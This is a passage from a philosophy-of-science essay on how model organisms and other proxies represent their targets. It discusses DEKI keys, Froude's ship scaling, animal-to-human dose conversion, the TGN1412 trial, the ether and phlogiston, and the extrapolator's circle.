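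Sartori doubts that a species itself has wide representational power. In his view, that power depends on which properties the animals exemplify in a given study and how researchers translate those properties. The fruit fly has been used in many kinds of research, but in a study of how DNA folds inside the cell it represents one narrow phenomenon. His view seems right for judging a single result. The mouse's record in cancer research is very weak evidence about whether mice and people with ALS respond alike to an antibiotic. Ankeny and Leonelli's broader notion is more useful for explaining why biologists keep returning to a few species, since the strains, tools and background knowledge from one project can be used in the next.

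### Samples or models?

Levy and Currie argue that biologists treat a laboratory animal, such as a fly, as a *specimen* of a wider class, much as a pollster treats a thousand voters as a sample of the electorate. In their view, the animal is therefore not a model in the same sense as the Lotka-Volterra equations. Volterra chose what went into his equations, so he could list the features they shared with the Adriatic fishery and judge whether these were enough to support conclusions about it. Biologists can't do this with a fly, because nobody chose most of its features and nobody knows them all.

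On this view, an inference from the specimen needs evidence that the class is uniform in the relevant respect. Shared ancestry can provide some of this evidence. Levy and Currie's other source is "circumstantial" evidence, which they illustrate with Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 work on the squid's giant nerve fibre. Hodgkin and Huxley showed that a nerve signal arises as the cell's membrane lets sodium and then potassium through more easily. Earlier experiments had found that changes in sodium and potassium affected cells from cuttlefish, frogs, crustaceans and other organisms in similar ways. Hodgkin and Huxley therefore suggested that the detailed mechanism might also be the same in these organisms.

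Levy and Currie accept that some experimenters use animals as theoretical models. In 1977, for example, Michael Wade bred populations of flour beetles under different regimes to compare selection among groups with selection among individuals. The beetles represented evolving populations in general, as a set of equations might, and Wade did not think his results applied especially to beetles or insects.

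In a later paper, which Sartori discusses, Currie and Levy add that a specimen represents its class by being a typical member obtained without bias, whereas a model represents the world by being about it. Sartori replies that a specimen is already an exemplar. A piece of turquoise cloth in a draper's window belongs to the class of turquoise cloths and also refers to those in the shop. Likewise, scientists study flies to form hypotheses about other organisms, so their results are about those organisms.

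He also doubts that unbiased sampling can determine which class a fly is a specimen of, because someone first has to choose the property and the class, and the same fly may be typical for one choice and untypical for another. Many model organisms also lack the property that researchers ascribe to the target. Flies, for instance, shape their chromosomes with a partly different set of proteins than humans do, so biologists have to match the proteins by function. In this respect the fly is not typical of a class that includes humans.

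Sartori has the better argument about whether specimens represent. But Levy and Currie were mainly concerned with what justifies the inference, and there a specimen's origin can matter. A swatch is good evidence about a roll of cloth if it comes from that roll. Sartori answers that coming from the wild is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify an inference, and that theoretical models also need background evidence before anyone can apply them. Both points are fair, but Morgan's flies were themselves sexually reproducing organisms. This gave his group a reason to extend its findings to other such organisms, which a set of equations alone could not have given.

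The ALS mice fit the specimen view poorly. They carry a mutated human gene, so no one could have drawn them from a wild population. At most, they are perhaps specimens of mammals with that mutation, a class that includes very few ALS patients. Even a real benefit in the mice would then have supported a claim about those few patients first, and extending it to the rest would have required further evidence that the cause of the disease makes no difference. On Sartori's account, researchers can ascribe the benefit to all patients from the start, but they must state which property of the mice they are using and what it becomes in patients, and then look for outside evidence that the resulting claim is true.

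### The organism as carrier

Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda (2025), in *Representing with model organisms*, agree with Levy and Currie that a laboratory animal is not itself a model, and with Sartori that scientists use it to represent things. To reconcile these views, they treat the animal as a carrier, like the tanks and pipes of the water machine. Frigg and Nguyen include the whole carrier in the model, but Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda include only the part that researchers interpret. On their view, the pump that circulates the water is not part of the model of the economy, although the machine would not run without it.

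Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda also narrow the target to a process in another organism. Sartori describes a population of fruit flies interpreted as a "genome-representation", which they find too vague. They say instead that certain processes in a fly's cells, interpreted as a mechanism of crossover, represent similar processes in another species. They point out that it would be strange to say that the flies represent a whole organism *as* a mechanism of crossover.

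Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda take the carrier to be an individual fly, because crossover happens inside individuals. Sartori usually takes it to be a laboratory population, because some properties appear only in the statistics. The breeding test supports him, since no single offspring can show a rate of 17 percent. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda could reply that each exchange still takes place in one animal. They already accept that in some studies the carrier is a population.

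Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda (2025), in *Modeling versatility as the hallmark of model organisms*, also argue that a species is a good model because it is versatile, meaning that many different models can be built on it. Each of those models represents particular processes, so each has its own scope. They attribute the special value of model organisms to their being evolved, standardised and able to change as they develop.

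For a finding to carry over, then, the mouse and the patient need to be alike only in the process under study. This makes it reasonable to use worms or yeast for narrow claims about cells. Sartori objects that researchers can't separate one property of an organism from all the others. He sees this as an advantage of living proxies, because they show how a mechanism relates to the rest of the body. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda agree that the parts are inseparable, but they hold that the model still doesn't include the whole animal.

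The rest of the animal can affect the result even when the model leaves it out. Minocycline might block the release of cytochrome c in patients, as it reportedly did in mice, and still harm them by worsening inflammation. The claim about the mechanism would then carry over without the claim about survival.

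## Translating a proxy's properties into claims about the target

A drug may work the same way in mice and people but require very different doses. Researchers who find a property in a proxy therefore have to decide what it corresponds to in the target. In the DEKI account, the rule they use is the *key*.

### Keys and copies

Frigg and Nguyen (2017), in *The Turn of the Valve*, take the idea of a key from maps. On a map with a scale of 1:20,000,000, Paris and New York are 29 centimetres apart. That distance on paper is P₁, the property the map exemplifies. The key multiplies it by 20 million to give a distance of 5,800 kilometres, which is Q₁, the property a reader ascribes to the cities.

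The simplest key is identity, which leaves a property unchanged. A decorator uses it to infer the colour of a wall from a paint sample. Identity is often the wrong key, even when it seems natural. On the London Underground map, red stands for the Central line, so a visitor who applied identity would wrongly expect red tunnels. Some keys are pure convention. Chemists read acidity from the colour of litmus paper, although redness does not resemble acidity.

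A key can also make a claim less precise. The Phillips-Newlyn machine had a known margin of error, so Frigg and Nguyen suggest that its users might replace an exact interest rate with a range of 4 percent either side of it. A rate of 5 percent in the model economy then becomes a rate between 4.8 and 5.2 percent in the real one. A more cautious user might conclude only that interest rates will fall if exports do, which is less useful but more likely to be true.

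In their later book, Nguyen and Frigg allow that a key need not be one-to-one, or even a mathematical function. Their theory requires a key but does not supply one. They describe the key as a blank that the model's users have to fill, and filling it can take years of experiment.

### A ship model at 1:25

The shipbuilder wants to know how much resistance the full-sized ship will meet, because that determines how powerful its engine must be. Suppose, using invented figures, that the ship is 200 metres long and has to travel at 10 metres per second, or about 19 knots. The model is 8 metres long, a scale of 1:25, and meets a resistance of 80 newtons in the towing tank. That is about the force needed to lift an 8-kilogram suitcase, and it is far too low an estimate for the ship. Multiplying it by 25 gives 2,000 newtons, which is still far too low.

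Nguyen and Frigg describe the solution that the engineer William Froude worked out in the nineteenth century. He divided the complete resistance R_C into two main parts, the friction of the water against the hull (R_F) and the resistance that comes from making waves (R_W):

R_C = R_F + R_W

Froude realised that the shipbuilder should compare the two hulls when they make the same pattern of waves, and that this does not happen at the same speed. It happens when they have the same *Froude number*, V/√(gL), where V is speed, L is length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Writing M for the model and T for the target, this means that

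V_M / V_T = √(L_M / L_T) = √(1/25) = 1/5

The shipbuilder therefore tows the model at 2 metres per second. She has to do this part of the translation in reverse, from ship to model, before she can measure anything.

At these matching speeds, wave resistance is proportional to displacement, the volume of water a floating hull pushes aside. Volume grows with the cube of length, so the ship's wave resistance is 25³ = 15,625 times the model's.

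Friction follows a different rule. Froude towed planks of various lengths through a tank in Torquay, with surfaces that included varnish, paraffin wax, tin foil and bare wood, and arrived at the formula

R_F = f S V^1.825

where S is the area of hull under water and f depends on the hull's length and roughness. The shipbuilder uses this formula to calculate the friction on her model. If it comes to 60 of the 80 newtons, the other 20 are wave resistance, and the ship's wave resistance is 20 × 15,625 = 312,500 newtons.

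She then uses the same formula to calculate the friction on the ship. The ship's underwater area is 25² = 625 times as large as the model's, and the speed term is about 18.9 (5^1.825) times as large. If f were the same for both hulls, the ship would meet about 11,800 times as much friction as the model, or 707,000 newtons. Its total resistance would be about 1.02 million newtons. Multiplying that by the ship's speed gives a power of 10.2 megawatts, before any losses in the engine and propeller.

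If she had multiplied all 80 newtons by 15,625, she would have got 1.25 million newtons and ordered an engine almost a quarter too powerful. The real error would probably be larger, because f is not the same for both hulls. Frigg and Nguyen note that the water's viscosity affects small objects disproportionately.

The shipbuilder's final claim therefore depends on both her model, which gave her the wave resistance, and Froude's measurements on planks, which gave her the rule for friction. AI researchers likewise rely on formulas fitted to other measurements when they use a scaling law to turn results from small models into claims about large ones.

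### From a mouse's dose to a person's

Copying a drug dose from an animal to a person usually means giving the same number of milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends a different method for choosing the first dose of a new drug in healthy volunteers. Its *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005) recommends starting from the highest dose that caused no significant increase in adverse effects in the animals. For most drugs that circulate through the body, researchers then convert this dose according to body surface area.

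If two bodies have the same shape, surface area grows with the square of length and weight with the cube, so area grows roughly as weight to the power 0.67. Suppose the total dose that a body can tolerate grows in the same way. The tolerable dose *per kilogram* then falls as bodies get heavier, and

human dose per kg = animal dose per kg × (animal weight / human weight)^0.33

A 20-gram mouse weighs 1/3,000 as much as a 60-kilogram person, and (1/3,000)^0.33 is about 0.071. A dose of 50 mg/kg in the mouse therefore becomes about 3.6 mg/kg in the person, or about 210 milligrams in total. Without scaling, the person would receive 3,000 milligrams, about fourteen times as much. Toxicologists often divide the mouse dose by about 12 instead, which gives roughly 4 mg/kg.

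The evidence for converting doses by body surface area comes mainly from cancer drugs. Studies in 1966 and 1970 found that the highest doses people could tolerate matched the toxic doses in animals fairly well when both were expressed per square metre of body surface. Later analyses of the same drugs found that scaling doses by body weight to the power of 0.75 fitted better than using 0.67. With the higher exponent, a mouse dose of 50 mg/kg converts to a human dose of about 6.8 mg/kg, nearly twice what the lower exponent gives. The FDA kept the lower exponent partly because it gives a more cautious starting dose.

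That is a sensible choice for a first trial in healthy people, but it means the key is not simply the best available estimate. A researcher who used the key to decide how much of a drug patients need might give them too little and wrongly conclude that the drug does not work. The FDA's method does not cover that decision, or how far to raise the dose after the first one.

The FDA allows for error in converting animal doses to human ones. Researchers convert the result from each species tested and normally use the lowest human dose, unless they have reason to think another species is more relevant. They then divide by a safety factor, usually at least 10, because people may be more sensitive than the animals or absorb the drug differently, and some side effects, such as severe headaches, may go unnoticed in animals. If 50 mg/kg was the highest harmless dose in mice, and mice were the species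 chosen, the first volunteer would receive no more than about 0.36 mg/kg.

Safety can also justify basing a human dose on a species other than the most relevant one. In one case the FDA describes, the rat was the most relevant species for how the drug acted, but the researchers based the human dose on the dog because dogs developed heart damage that doctors could not have monitored in volunteers.

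### Limit keys

The sphere moves through a vacuum and the car will move through air, so the stunt planner cannot simply rescale the sphere's speed. Nguyen and Frigg suggest treating the vacuum as a limiting case. Let M(r) be a model of the jump in which r is the amount of air resistance. The planner's model is M(0), and a more realistic model has an r above zero. If the path in M(r) approaches the path in M(0) as r shrinks to zero, then the vacuum path is a good approximation when air resistance is small. Someone who reasons this way is using a *limit key*.

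The limit also has to be *regular*, meaning that the value a quantity approaches must equal its value at the limit. A limit where these values differ is called *singular*. Suppose g(x) is 1 for every x except 0, where it is 2. As x approaches 0, g(x) stays at 1, so anyone who used g(0) to estimate g(x) for any other x would be wrong. Nguyen and Frigg state that the limit is provably regular for the path of a sphere under a simple law of air resistance.

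A limit key supports only an approximate claim about the target. Air slows the car, so it would fall just short at the 34 kilometres an hour calculated for the sphere and needs to go somewhat faster.

The car is also not a sphere, and the bridge is not perfectly flat. Nobody could list every such difference, let alone prove that each limit is regular. Nguyen and Frigg accept that the planner must rely on general knowledge of how objects move and assume that no limit is singular. They defend this assumption by pointing to how often mechanical models succeed. That is a good reason to trust it in mechanics, but it gives less support to similar reasoning in fields where models succeed less often.

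Sartori applies the idea to biology with the example of RAW 264.7, a line of immune cells that never stop dividing. Normal cells do stop, so researchers who study this line have to allow for the difference.

Sartori does not spell out the key, but a simplified case shows how one might work. Suppose that a normal cell and its descendants all divide in step, stop after N divisions, and never die. After k rounds of division, one cell has become 2^k cells. This is true of both the normal and the immortal population as long as k is no greater than N, so the immortal line can be used to predict early growth exactly. But however large N is, the normal population eventually stops growing, while the immortal one never does. The limit is therefore singular for the question of whether growth ever ends, and the immortal line cannot be used to answer that question for normal cells.

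### Different parts with the same function

Some differences between proxy and target are differences in kind. Cells fold their DNA into domains, and the folding affects which genes are active. In vertebrates, the protein CTCF does the most to form the borders between domains. Flies have their own version of CTCF, but Moretti and colleagues report in a 2020 review, which Sartori discusses, that it appears at only 28 percent of the borders. Other fly proteins, including BEAF-32, CP190 and Chromator, are probably more important.

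A biologist who used an identity key would wrongly conclude that CTCF plays a minor part in folding human DNA. For such cases, Sartori proposes a *functional identity key*, which matches elements of a mechanism in the proxy with elements of a mechanism in the target, provided that the two mechanisms have the same overall function and the matched elements do the same job within them. Here both mechanisms shape the genome, and the key matches the group of fly proteins that form borders with the group that does so in humans. It matches the groups as wholes, so no single fly protein needs a human counterpart.

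The resulting claim is only that human cells might also use a set of proteins to form borders between domains. The names of the fly proteins and the 28 percent figure do not carry over, so biologists have to study human cells to find out which proteins form the borders there.

Other cases need several kinds of matching at once. Some roundworms have a gene related to BRCA1, a human gene associated with breast cancer. Worms have no breasts, so a researcher using them to study the gene's link to the disease has to match more than the genes. Sartori suggests matching the genes by common ancestry and the abnormal growth of cells by its mechanism.

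### The key and the repertoire

Ankeny and Leonelli also use the DEKI account, but they define a key much more broadly. Theirs includes general principles, such as the idea that evolution has conserved many genes and mechanisms across species. It also includes how well the organism fits with other models, such as simulations, and how easily researchers can work with it. Sartori equates this broad key with what Ankeny and Leonelli call the *repertoire*, the body of knowledge, habits and institutions that supports research on model organisms. Their repertoire includes databases, long-term funding, data-sharing rules and the stock centres that supply standard strains.

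Sartori calls the rule that translates particular properties a *local key*. The principle of conservation gives biologists a reason to expect that flies and humans share some machinery, but nobody can work out a dose or a list of proteins from it. He mainly argues that researchers have to say exactly what they are claiming about the target before they can use the repertoire to judge whether the claim is true. The local key matters for derivational correctness and the repertoire for factual correctness, though he adds that in practice each helps to revise the other.

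The separation is useful because an appeal to conservation can make a vague claim sound well supported. But Ankeny and Leonelli's broader notion helps explain why scientists use the keys they do. They read Frigg and Nguyen as letting researchers choose any key they find useful. They object that a biologist's colleagues must accept the key too. Communities that study model organisms develop shared commitments over decades, which limit the choice of key. Dose conversion fits this picture. Toxicologists kept scaling doses by body surface area after analyses of the original drugs had favoured a different exponent, though caution was also a reason.

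Shared habits can also limit the claims researchers can make. According to Ankeny and Leonelli, the "placelessness" of model organisms makes results from them hard to use in studies of how organisms vary with climate or soil.

### Weber's objection

The philosopher Marcel Weber doubts that an organism can have a key in the way that a set of equations does. In a 2014 footnote that Sartori quotes, he argues that a theoretical model must come with a function that specifies what each part stands for, such as F for force in a mechanical model. He holds that no such function is uniquely defined for a model organism, because biologists use the organism for many purposes and only some of these involve representing anything. For instance, they have used fruit flies to develop a technique for copying stretches of DNA when they know only where these lie on a chromosome.

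Sartori agrees that developing a technique is not representation, but he sees no conflict between the two uses. Researchers can use the same population of flies for both, just as physicists can develop a mathematical method on a model that they also use to represent something.

Sartori also denies that equations have a single fixed mapping. No real population corresponds exactly to the prey in the Lotka-Volterra model. Scientists also move models from one subject to another, and have used models of fluids to represent electromagnetism and models of particles to represent stock markets. If a model needed one mapping for all its uses, these would not count as models either. On his view, a key has to cover only the properties that a proxy exemplifies in a particular study.

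This answers Weber's demand for a unique mapping, but a practical difference between the two kinds of work remains. Someone who applies the Lotka-Volterra equations to lynx normally has to state what x and y stand for, because the equations are useless otherwise, whereas a biologist can report what happened to some worms without stating what it would correspond to in a human. If each study needs its own key, readers of a study that omits it cannot get it from the organism's reputation or from earlier research on the organism.

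### When a paper leaves its key unstated

Sartori gives the example of a 2021 study in which Nambyiah and Brown examined how anaesthetic drugs impair the behaviour of the roundworm *C. elegans*. They present their results as relevant to humans but, according to Sartori, say little about how a worm's behaviour translates into a person's.

Suppose that worms exposed to an anaesthetic became slower at finding food. One reader might infer that patients will move more slowly after an operation, and another that they will have trouble learning. A third might infer only that the drug harms similar nerve cells in both species. If patients later turned out to learn normally, that would count against the second claim but not necessarily against the other two. Unless the researchers state what the worms' slowness corresponds to in humans, readers can't tell which human evidence would show that the researchers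 were wrong, and anyone defending the worm study can wait for the human results and then choose the interpretation that fits.

The minocycline experiment shows how much it can matter whether an effect is translated as an absolute amount or as a proportion. Treated mice lived 11 days longer on average than untreated ones, a gain of about 9 percent. A patient who would otherwise have died at 65 would gain 11 days if the absolute figure carried over, but nearly six years if the gain were the same share of a whole lifespan.

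But patients join a trial after their symptoms begin, so a third possibility is to compare survival from that point. Going by the reported averages, untreated mice lived about 36 days after their movement problems began, and treated mice only about 28. Translated this way, the same experiment suggests that patients on minocycline would die sooner after their symptoms began than untreated patients.

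We can't conclude that the mouse results predicted the failure of the human trial. The mice received the drug before they had symptoms, so it may have delayed the start of the disease without speeding up what followed, and the later retests suggest that the whole effect may have been noise. Still, "minocycline prolonged survival in mice" is compatible with all three calculations, so a reader who wants to know what it implies for patients needs to know which one, if any, the researchers had in mind.

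## How a proxy misrepresents: wrong properties and missing targets

Sartori gives the example of a treasure hunter who reads a map exactly as its legend instructs but digs in an empty cavern. The conclusion that the treasure lies under the X is derivationally correct, because it follows from the map's rules, but not factually correct, because there is no treasure there.

Frigg and Nguyen drew this distinction in *DEKI and the Mislocation of Justification* (2022), in reply to Millson and Risjord's criticism of DEKI. By their definition, a derivationally correct inference also uses only premises that belong to the representation.

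A conclusion can also be true when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Multiplying all 80 newtons of the model ship's resistance by 15,625 gave 1.25 million newtons, whereas Froude's method gave 1.02 million. If barnacles had roughened the real hull enough to raise its friction by a third, the ship would have met about 1.25 million newtons of resistance, and a shipbuilder who had simply multiplied would have ordered the right engine by luck. One success is therefore weak evidence for a method, and one failure is not very informative either, because it doesn't show which step was at fault.

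### Faults in the proxy and faults in the key

Sometimes a proxy lacks the property researchers thought they saw in it. Minocycline's apparent benefit in mice, for example, was probably not real, and if so, no key for translating the mouse results to patients could have produced a sound claim.

Models made of equations can have the same fault. Nguyen and Frigg point out that claims can be true or false *in* a model, whatever the world is like. In the stunt planner's model, it is true that the sphere follows a parabola once it leaves the slope, although the planner never wrote that into the description, and false that the sphere loses mass on the way. A planner who makes an algebra mistake gets a formula that is false even of the imaginary sphere.

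A key can enlarge a fault of this kind. Suppose the gauge in the towing tank reads 80 newtons when the model's resistance is 70. Friction accounts for 60 of them, so the true wave resistance is 10 newtons, but the shipbuilder calculates 20. Her estimate of the ship's wave resistance is then twice what it should be, and her estimate of the ship's total resistance is about 18 percent too high, although the gauge reading was only 14 percent too high.

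Even if the proxy has the property, the key may be wrong, as it would be if someone multiplied the model ship's resistance by 25. Mapmakers usually fix their key in advance, but Sartori notes that researchers who study model organisms usually have to work theirs out, and they can get it wrong.

The key is part of the representation, so an inference that uses a wrong key can still be derivationally correct. The shipbuilder who believes in multiplying by 25, and does so without a slip, has followed her own rules. If her colleague accepts Froude's method but forgets to separate out the friction, he has broken the rules of his method and can find the mistake by checking his work. She can only find hers by comparing her predictions with real ships. She will probably need several, because one underpowered ship might have a fouled hull, whereas a whole fleet of them would suggest that the rule is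 at fault.

### Idealisation and error

The stunt planner's vacuum is an *idealisation*, a deliberate departure from what the target is like. She does not claim that there is no air over the Thames, and she uses the limit key to treat the sphere's speed as an approximation. An idealisation leads to error only when someone attributes to the target a property that depends on the false assumption, without correcting for it.

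Nguyen and Frigg mention Fibonacci's model of population growth, which starts with one newborn pair of rabbits. Every pair produces another pair each month from the age of two months, and no rabbit dies or runs out of food. The model has 144 pairs in the twelfth month and about 1.5 trillion in the sixtieth. It may be a fair guide to the first few months if its key restricts the claim to a young population with plenty to eat. The same assumption that rabbits never die makes the long-run figure absurd when it is applied to a real field.

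The right correction also depends on the target. Sartori describes Galileo's model of a ball rolling in a U-shaped cavity, which exemplifies the principle of inertia: a moving body keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it. The principle applies almost unchanged to an object between the stars, where friction is negligible. For a ball on a carpet, it describes only what would happen without friction.

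Researchers can easily call a false assumption an idealisation after a prediction has failed. This defence is more convincing if they said beforehand how their key would deal with the assumption, but they can do this only for differences between the proxy and the target that they already know about.

### TGN1412

In 2006 six people became dangerously ill because of a difference of this kind. The German company TeGenero was developing an antibody called TGN1412 to treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. An antibody is a protein that attaches to one particular kind of molecule, in this case CD28, a receptor on T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. T cells normally need a signal besides the one from CD28 to become active, but TGN1412 could activate them without it. TeGenero tested the antibody's safety in cynomolgus monkeys because it also attached to their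 CD28. The monkeys tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram for four weeks.

On 13 March 2006, at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men each received 0.1 mg/kg of the drug, and two others received a placebo. Per kilogram, the men's dose was one five-hundredth of what the monkeys had tolerated. It was also low by the usual conversion, which divides a monkey's dose per kilogram by about 3 to adjust for body surface area, then by 10 as a safety factor. That would have allowed about 1.6 mg/kg.

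Suntharalingam and colleagues (2006) treated the men in intensive care and reported their reactions in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412*. Within 90 minutes, all six had a violent inflammatory reaction, with headaches, muscle pain, nausea and low blood pressure. Their bodies were releasing large amounts of cytokines, proteins that immune cells use as signals. Within 12 to 16 hours, they were critically ill, with lung injury and kidney failure. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support, for 8 and 16 days.

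Four years later, *Monoclonal antibody TGN1412 trial failure explained by species differences* (Eastwood et al., 2010) traced the discrepancy to one type of T cell. Effector memory cells remain in the body after an infection and respond quickly if it returns. In humans, the CD4+ cells of this type carry CD28, and the paper identified these cells as the most likely source of the cytokines. The monkeys' equivalent cells lack CD28, so TGN1412 could not activate them.

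In DEKI's terms, the inference failed at imputation, because it attributed to people a property they lacked, that of being able to safely receive 0.1 mg/kg. The other steps were sound. The monkeys did tolerate the drug, everyone knew the tests were meant to protect people, and the dose conversion contained no error.

Someone could reasonably blame the key instead, since the researchers assumed that people would tolerate whatever monkeys tolerated, once the dose was adjusted. Someone else might say the monkeys were supposed to show what happens when a drug activates CD28 throughout a primate's immune system, but didn't, because some of the relevant cells had no CD28. Where the failure lies depends on how we describe the claim, and it is harder to locate when the claim is vague.

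More monkeys would not have helped on any of these descriptions, because the missing information was about human cells. A larger safety factor might have spared the men, but nobody could have calculated it from the monkey results, which gave no sign of a dose at which this reaction begins. An expert group set up by the British government later recommended that, for drugs of this kind, researchers estimate the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, rather than rely only on the highest dose that is harmless in animals. We can't infer from one disaster how often animal safety tests mislead, but this one shows that a result can hold in a closely related species and be badly wrong about people.

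### The ether and phlogiston

A model can also turn out to have no target. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light needs a medium to travel through, as sound does, and called this medium the *ether*. In 1861 and 1862 James Clerk Maxwell published a model of it as a mass of tiny spinning cells, with small particles between them that worked like the idle wheels in a machine. He calculated that waves would cross such a medium at a speed within 2 percent of the measured speed of light, and concluded that light consists of waves in the same medium that produces electric and magnetic effects. Later experiments failed to detect the Earth's movement through the ether, and physicists gradually abandoned it after Einstein's theory of relativity made it unnecessary.

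Denotation is a relation between a symbol and a thing, so it cannot hold if the thing does not exist. The DEKI account requires a model to denote its target, so on that account Maxwell's model never represented the ether. It was still plainly a model of some kind, and physicists could be right or wrong about what happened in it. Nguyen and Frigg use Goodman's distinction to classify it as an *ether-representation* that is not a representation *of* the ether, just as Raphael's painting of Saint George contains a dragon-picture although there are no dragons.

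The model is an ether-representation because of its interpretation, which pairs features of the model with features that an ether would have. Physicists can pair them whether or not there is an ether, just as a shipbuilder can label the bow and stern of a model for a ship that is never built. The model can therefore exemplify properties such as the speed of its waves. But no one can ascribe that speed to the ether, correctly or incorrectly, because the ether does not exist.

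Even when a model's target exists, the model may portray a different kind of thing. According to Nguyen and Frigg, the Chicago police have used models of epidemics to study crime. Such a model is an epidemic-representation whose target is crime. Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom is a more ordinary case, because it both portrays and represents hydrogen.

Phlogiston is a more complicated example. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that a burning material gives off a substance, phlogiston, which the surrounding air absorbs. In 1774 Joseph Priestley produced a gas in which a candle burned unusually brightly. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it contained little or no phlogiston and could therefore absorb more. Antoine Lavoisier later named the gas oxygen. The word "phlogiston" referred to nothing, but when Priestley used "dephlogisticated air" for the gas in his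 apparatus, he was arguably referring to something real that he had misunderstood.

We therefore have to check a model's denotation part by part. The DEKI definition allows parts of a model to denote parts of its target. A phlogiston model of a burning candle can have a real target, the candle, and its parts can denote the wax and the air. But the part that portrays phlogiston denotes nothing. Correcting such a model may mean removing parts, relabelling them, or doing some of each. Chemists could keep many of Priestley's observations after they gave up his phlogiston explanation.

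### Can a model represent what does not exist?

Philosophers disagree about whether models like Maxwell's represent anything, partly because they disagree about what representation is. Nguyen and Frigg note in their survey that Suárez can easily accept such models, because his "representational force", unlike denotation, does not require the target to exist. Adam Toon treats a model as an instruction to imagine something about its target. He holds that when there is no target, people are to imagine something about a fictional character instead. Arnon Levy also bases his account on imagination but wants to avoid fictional characters, so he concludes that a supposed model without a target is not a model. His conclusion seems too severe, since it implies that physicists who worked on the ether for decades were not modelling.

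Nguyen and Frigg's own solution has also met with objections. Wright (2024), in *James Nguyen and Roman Frigg*, a review of their book, asks why denotation should count as the core of representation if some representations do without it. He suggests that the theory could drop denotation and become "EKI". But imputation would have to go too, because it also needs something to ascribe properties to. That would leave an object with an interpretation and some exemplified properties, perhaps with a key, and Nguyen and Frigg already count an interpreted object as a model. Their view is more consistent than Wright allows, though it has the awkward result that an "ether-representation" does not, in their main sense, represent.

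Wright also asks whether an attempt to represent can be so inaccurate that it no longer counts as a representation, just as counterfeit money is not money. On the DEKI account, the number of false claims makes no difference. A model can get every property of an existing target wrong and still represent it, while a model of the ether fails to represent a target because it doesn't denote anything.

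Verreault-Julien (2022) argues in *Representing Non-actual Targets?* that philosophers on both sides have often misidentified the target. He thinks a theory of these models should fit scientific practice, where people do learn from them, and should not introduce mysterious objects needlessly. In his view, Frigg and Nguyen's account fits practice poorly. He objects to the mysterious objects in Weisberg's account, which takes the targets to be possibilities, and in Suárez's, which allows fictional targets, because it is unclear what such objects are or how anyone could investigate them.

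Verreault-Julien proposes asking instead what scientists use the model to reason about. One of his cases is an imaginary machine that the physicist Richard Feynman discussed in his lectures. Gas molecules strike a small paddle wheel at random, and a ratchet is supposed to let the wheel turn in only one direction, so that the machine could do work for ever by drawing on the surrounding heat. Feynman showed that, left to itself, the machine would in the long run be no more likely to turn one way than the other. Weisberg takes the model's target to be an impossible machine. Verreault-Julien replies that the target is the actual world, because people use the model to learn why no real machine can work like this, and patent examiners reject actual designs on the same grounds.

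He treats the Hawk-Dove model in biology similarly. John Maynard Smith and George Price used it in 1973 to study contests between highly simplified animals, but they wanted to explain why real animals of the same species rarely use their most dangerous weapons on each other. A model can also represent a real thing as being in a state it isn't in. If Verreault-Julien models his intact coffee mug as broken, the target is still his mug.

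This approach suits Maxwell's model well. The model had no target if physicists used it to draw conclusions about the ether, but if they used it to draw conclusions about light and electromagnetism, it had a real target and represented at least one important property of it nearly correctly. Verreault-Julien accepts that the same model can suggest false claims about one thing and true claims about another, and that scientists may switch targets when they learn that the original does not exist.

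However, people can rescue almost any failed model by switching to a real target that it happens to fit, much as an unstated key lets them choose an interpretation after seeing the results. Maxwell's result about light is impressive because he drew the conclusion himself, decades before physicists gave up the ether. A model deserves less credit for fitting a target that someone supplies only after the original turns out not to exist, until it yields a new claim about the new target that people can check.

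Ship designers and researchers who study small AI models to learn about future systems know that their targets do not exist yet, whereas the physicists who modelled the ether thought that theirs did. Claims about a future target are conditional on what someone eventually builds, and may become testable later.

### Locating a failure

These faults can all end in the same false claim, but they leave different evidence and need different repairs.

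| Failure | How it shows itself | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy lacks the property | Stricter tests on the proxy do not reproduce the result | Better measurements, or larger and better controlled studies of the proxy |
| The user breaks the representation's rules | Another person gets a different answer from the same model and key | Correcting the derivation |
| The key is wrong | The proxy result holds up, but predictions err in a similar way for many targets | A new key, tested on targets with known properties |
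| The target lacks the imputed property | The proxy result holds up and the key has worked elsewhere, but this target behaves differently | Evidence about the target's own workings, and often a narrower claim |
| The model denotes nothing | Repeated searches fail to find the supposed target | Giving up the claim, or testing the model afresh on a real target |
| The model denotes something other than its users suppose | The observations hold up, but the users' description of the thing conflicts with other evidence | A new description of the target, and a fresh check of the key |

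## Justifying a transferred claim without already knowing the answer

Scientists examined cells, without giving anyone the drug, and found the difference between monkeys and people that made TGN1412 dangerous. TeGenero could in principle have found it before the London trial, but monkeys might differ from people in many ways, and the company would have had to know which cells to examine. Anyone who wants to justify a claim about a target in advance faces a similar problem, because they need evidence that the proxy is suitable before they learn what they are using it to find out.

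### The extrapolator's circle

Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*. We can set it out as an argument:

1. A finding about a proxy justifies a claim about the target only if researchers have good reason to believe that the two are alike in the ways that matter to the claim.
2. Researchers have good reason to believe this only if they know how the relevant causes work in the target.
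3. If they know how the relevant causes work in the target, they can tell whether the claim is true without the proxy.
4. Therefore, a finding about a proxy either fails to justify the claim or is not needed to justify it.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a simple case. Suppose X causes Y in the proxy through an intermediate step, Z. To check that the target works the same way, a researcher might try to learn whether X causes Z and Z causes Y in the target. But a researcher who establishes both links already knows that X causes Y in the target, without needing the proxy.

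The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks proxies can justify claims has to reject one of them. The second premise looks weakest, because people can know part of how something works. Steel therefore requires a method of extrapolation to work with only partial information about the target, too little to establish the claim by itself. He also requires it to work when the proxy and the target differ in ways that affect the result, since they nearly always do.

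### The case for pessimism

LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, doubt that animal experiments can meet these requirements. They think laboratory animals are a good source of hypotheses, which researchers can then test in people, but are probably unsuitable for testing hypotheses about people.

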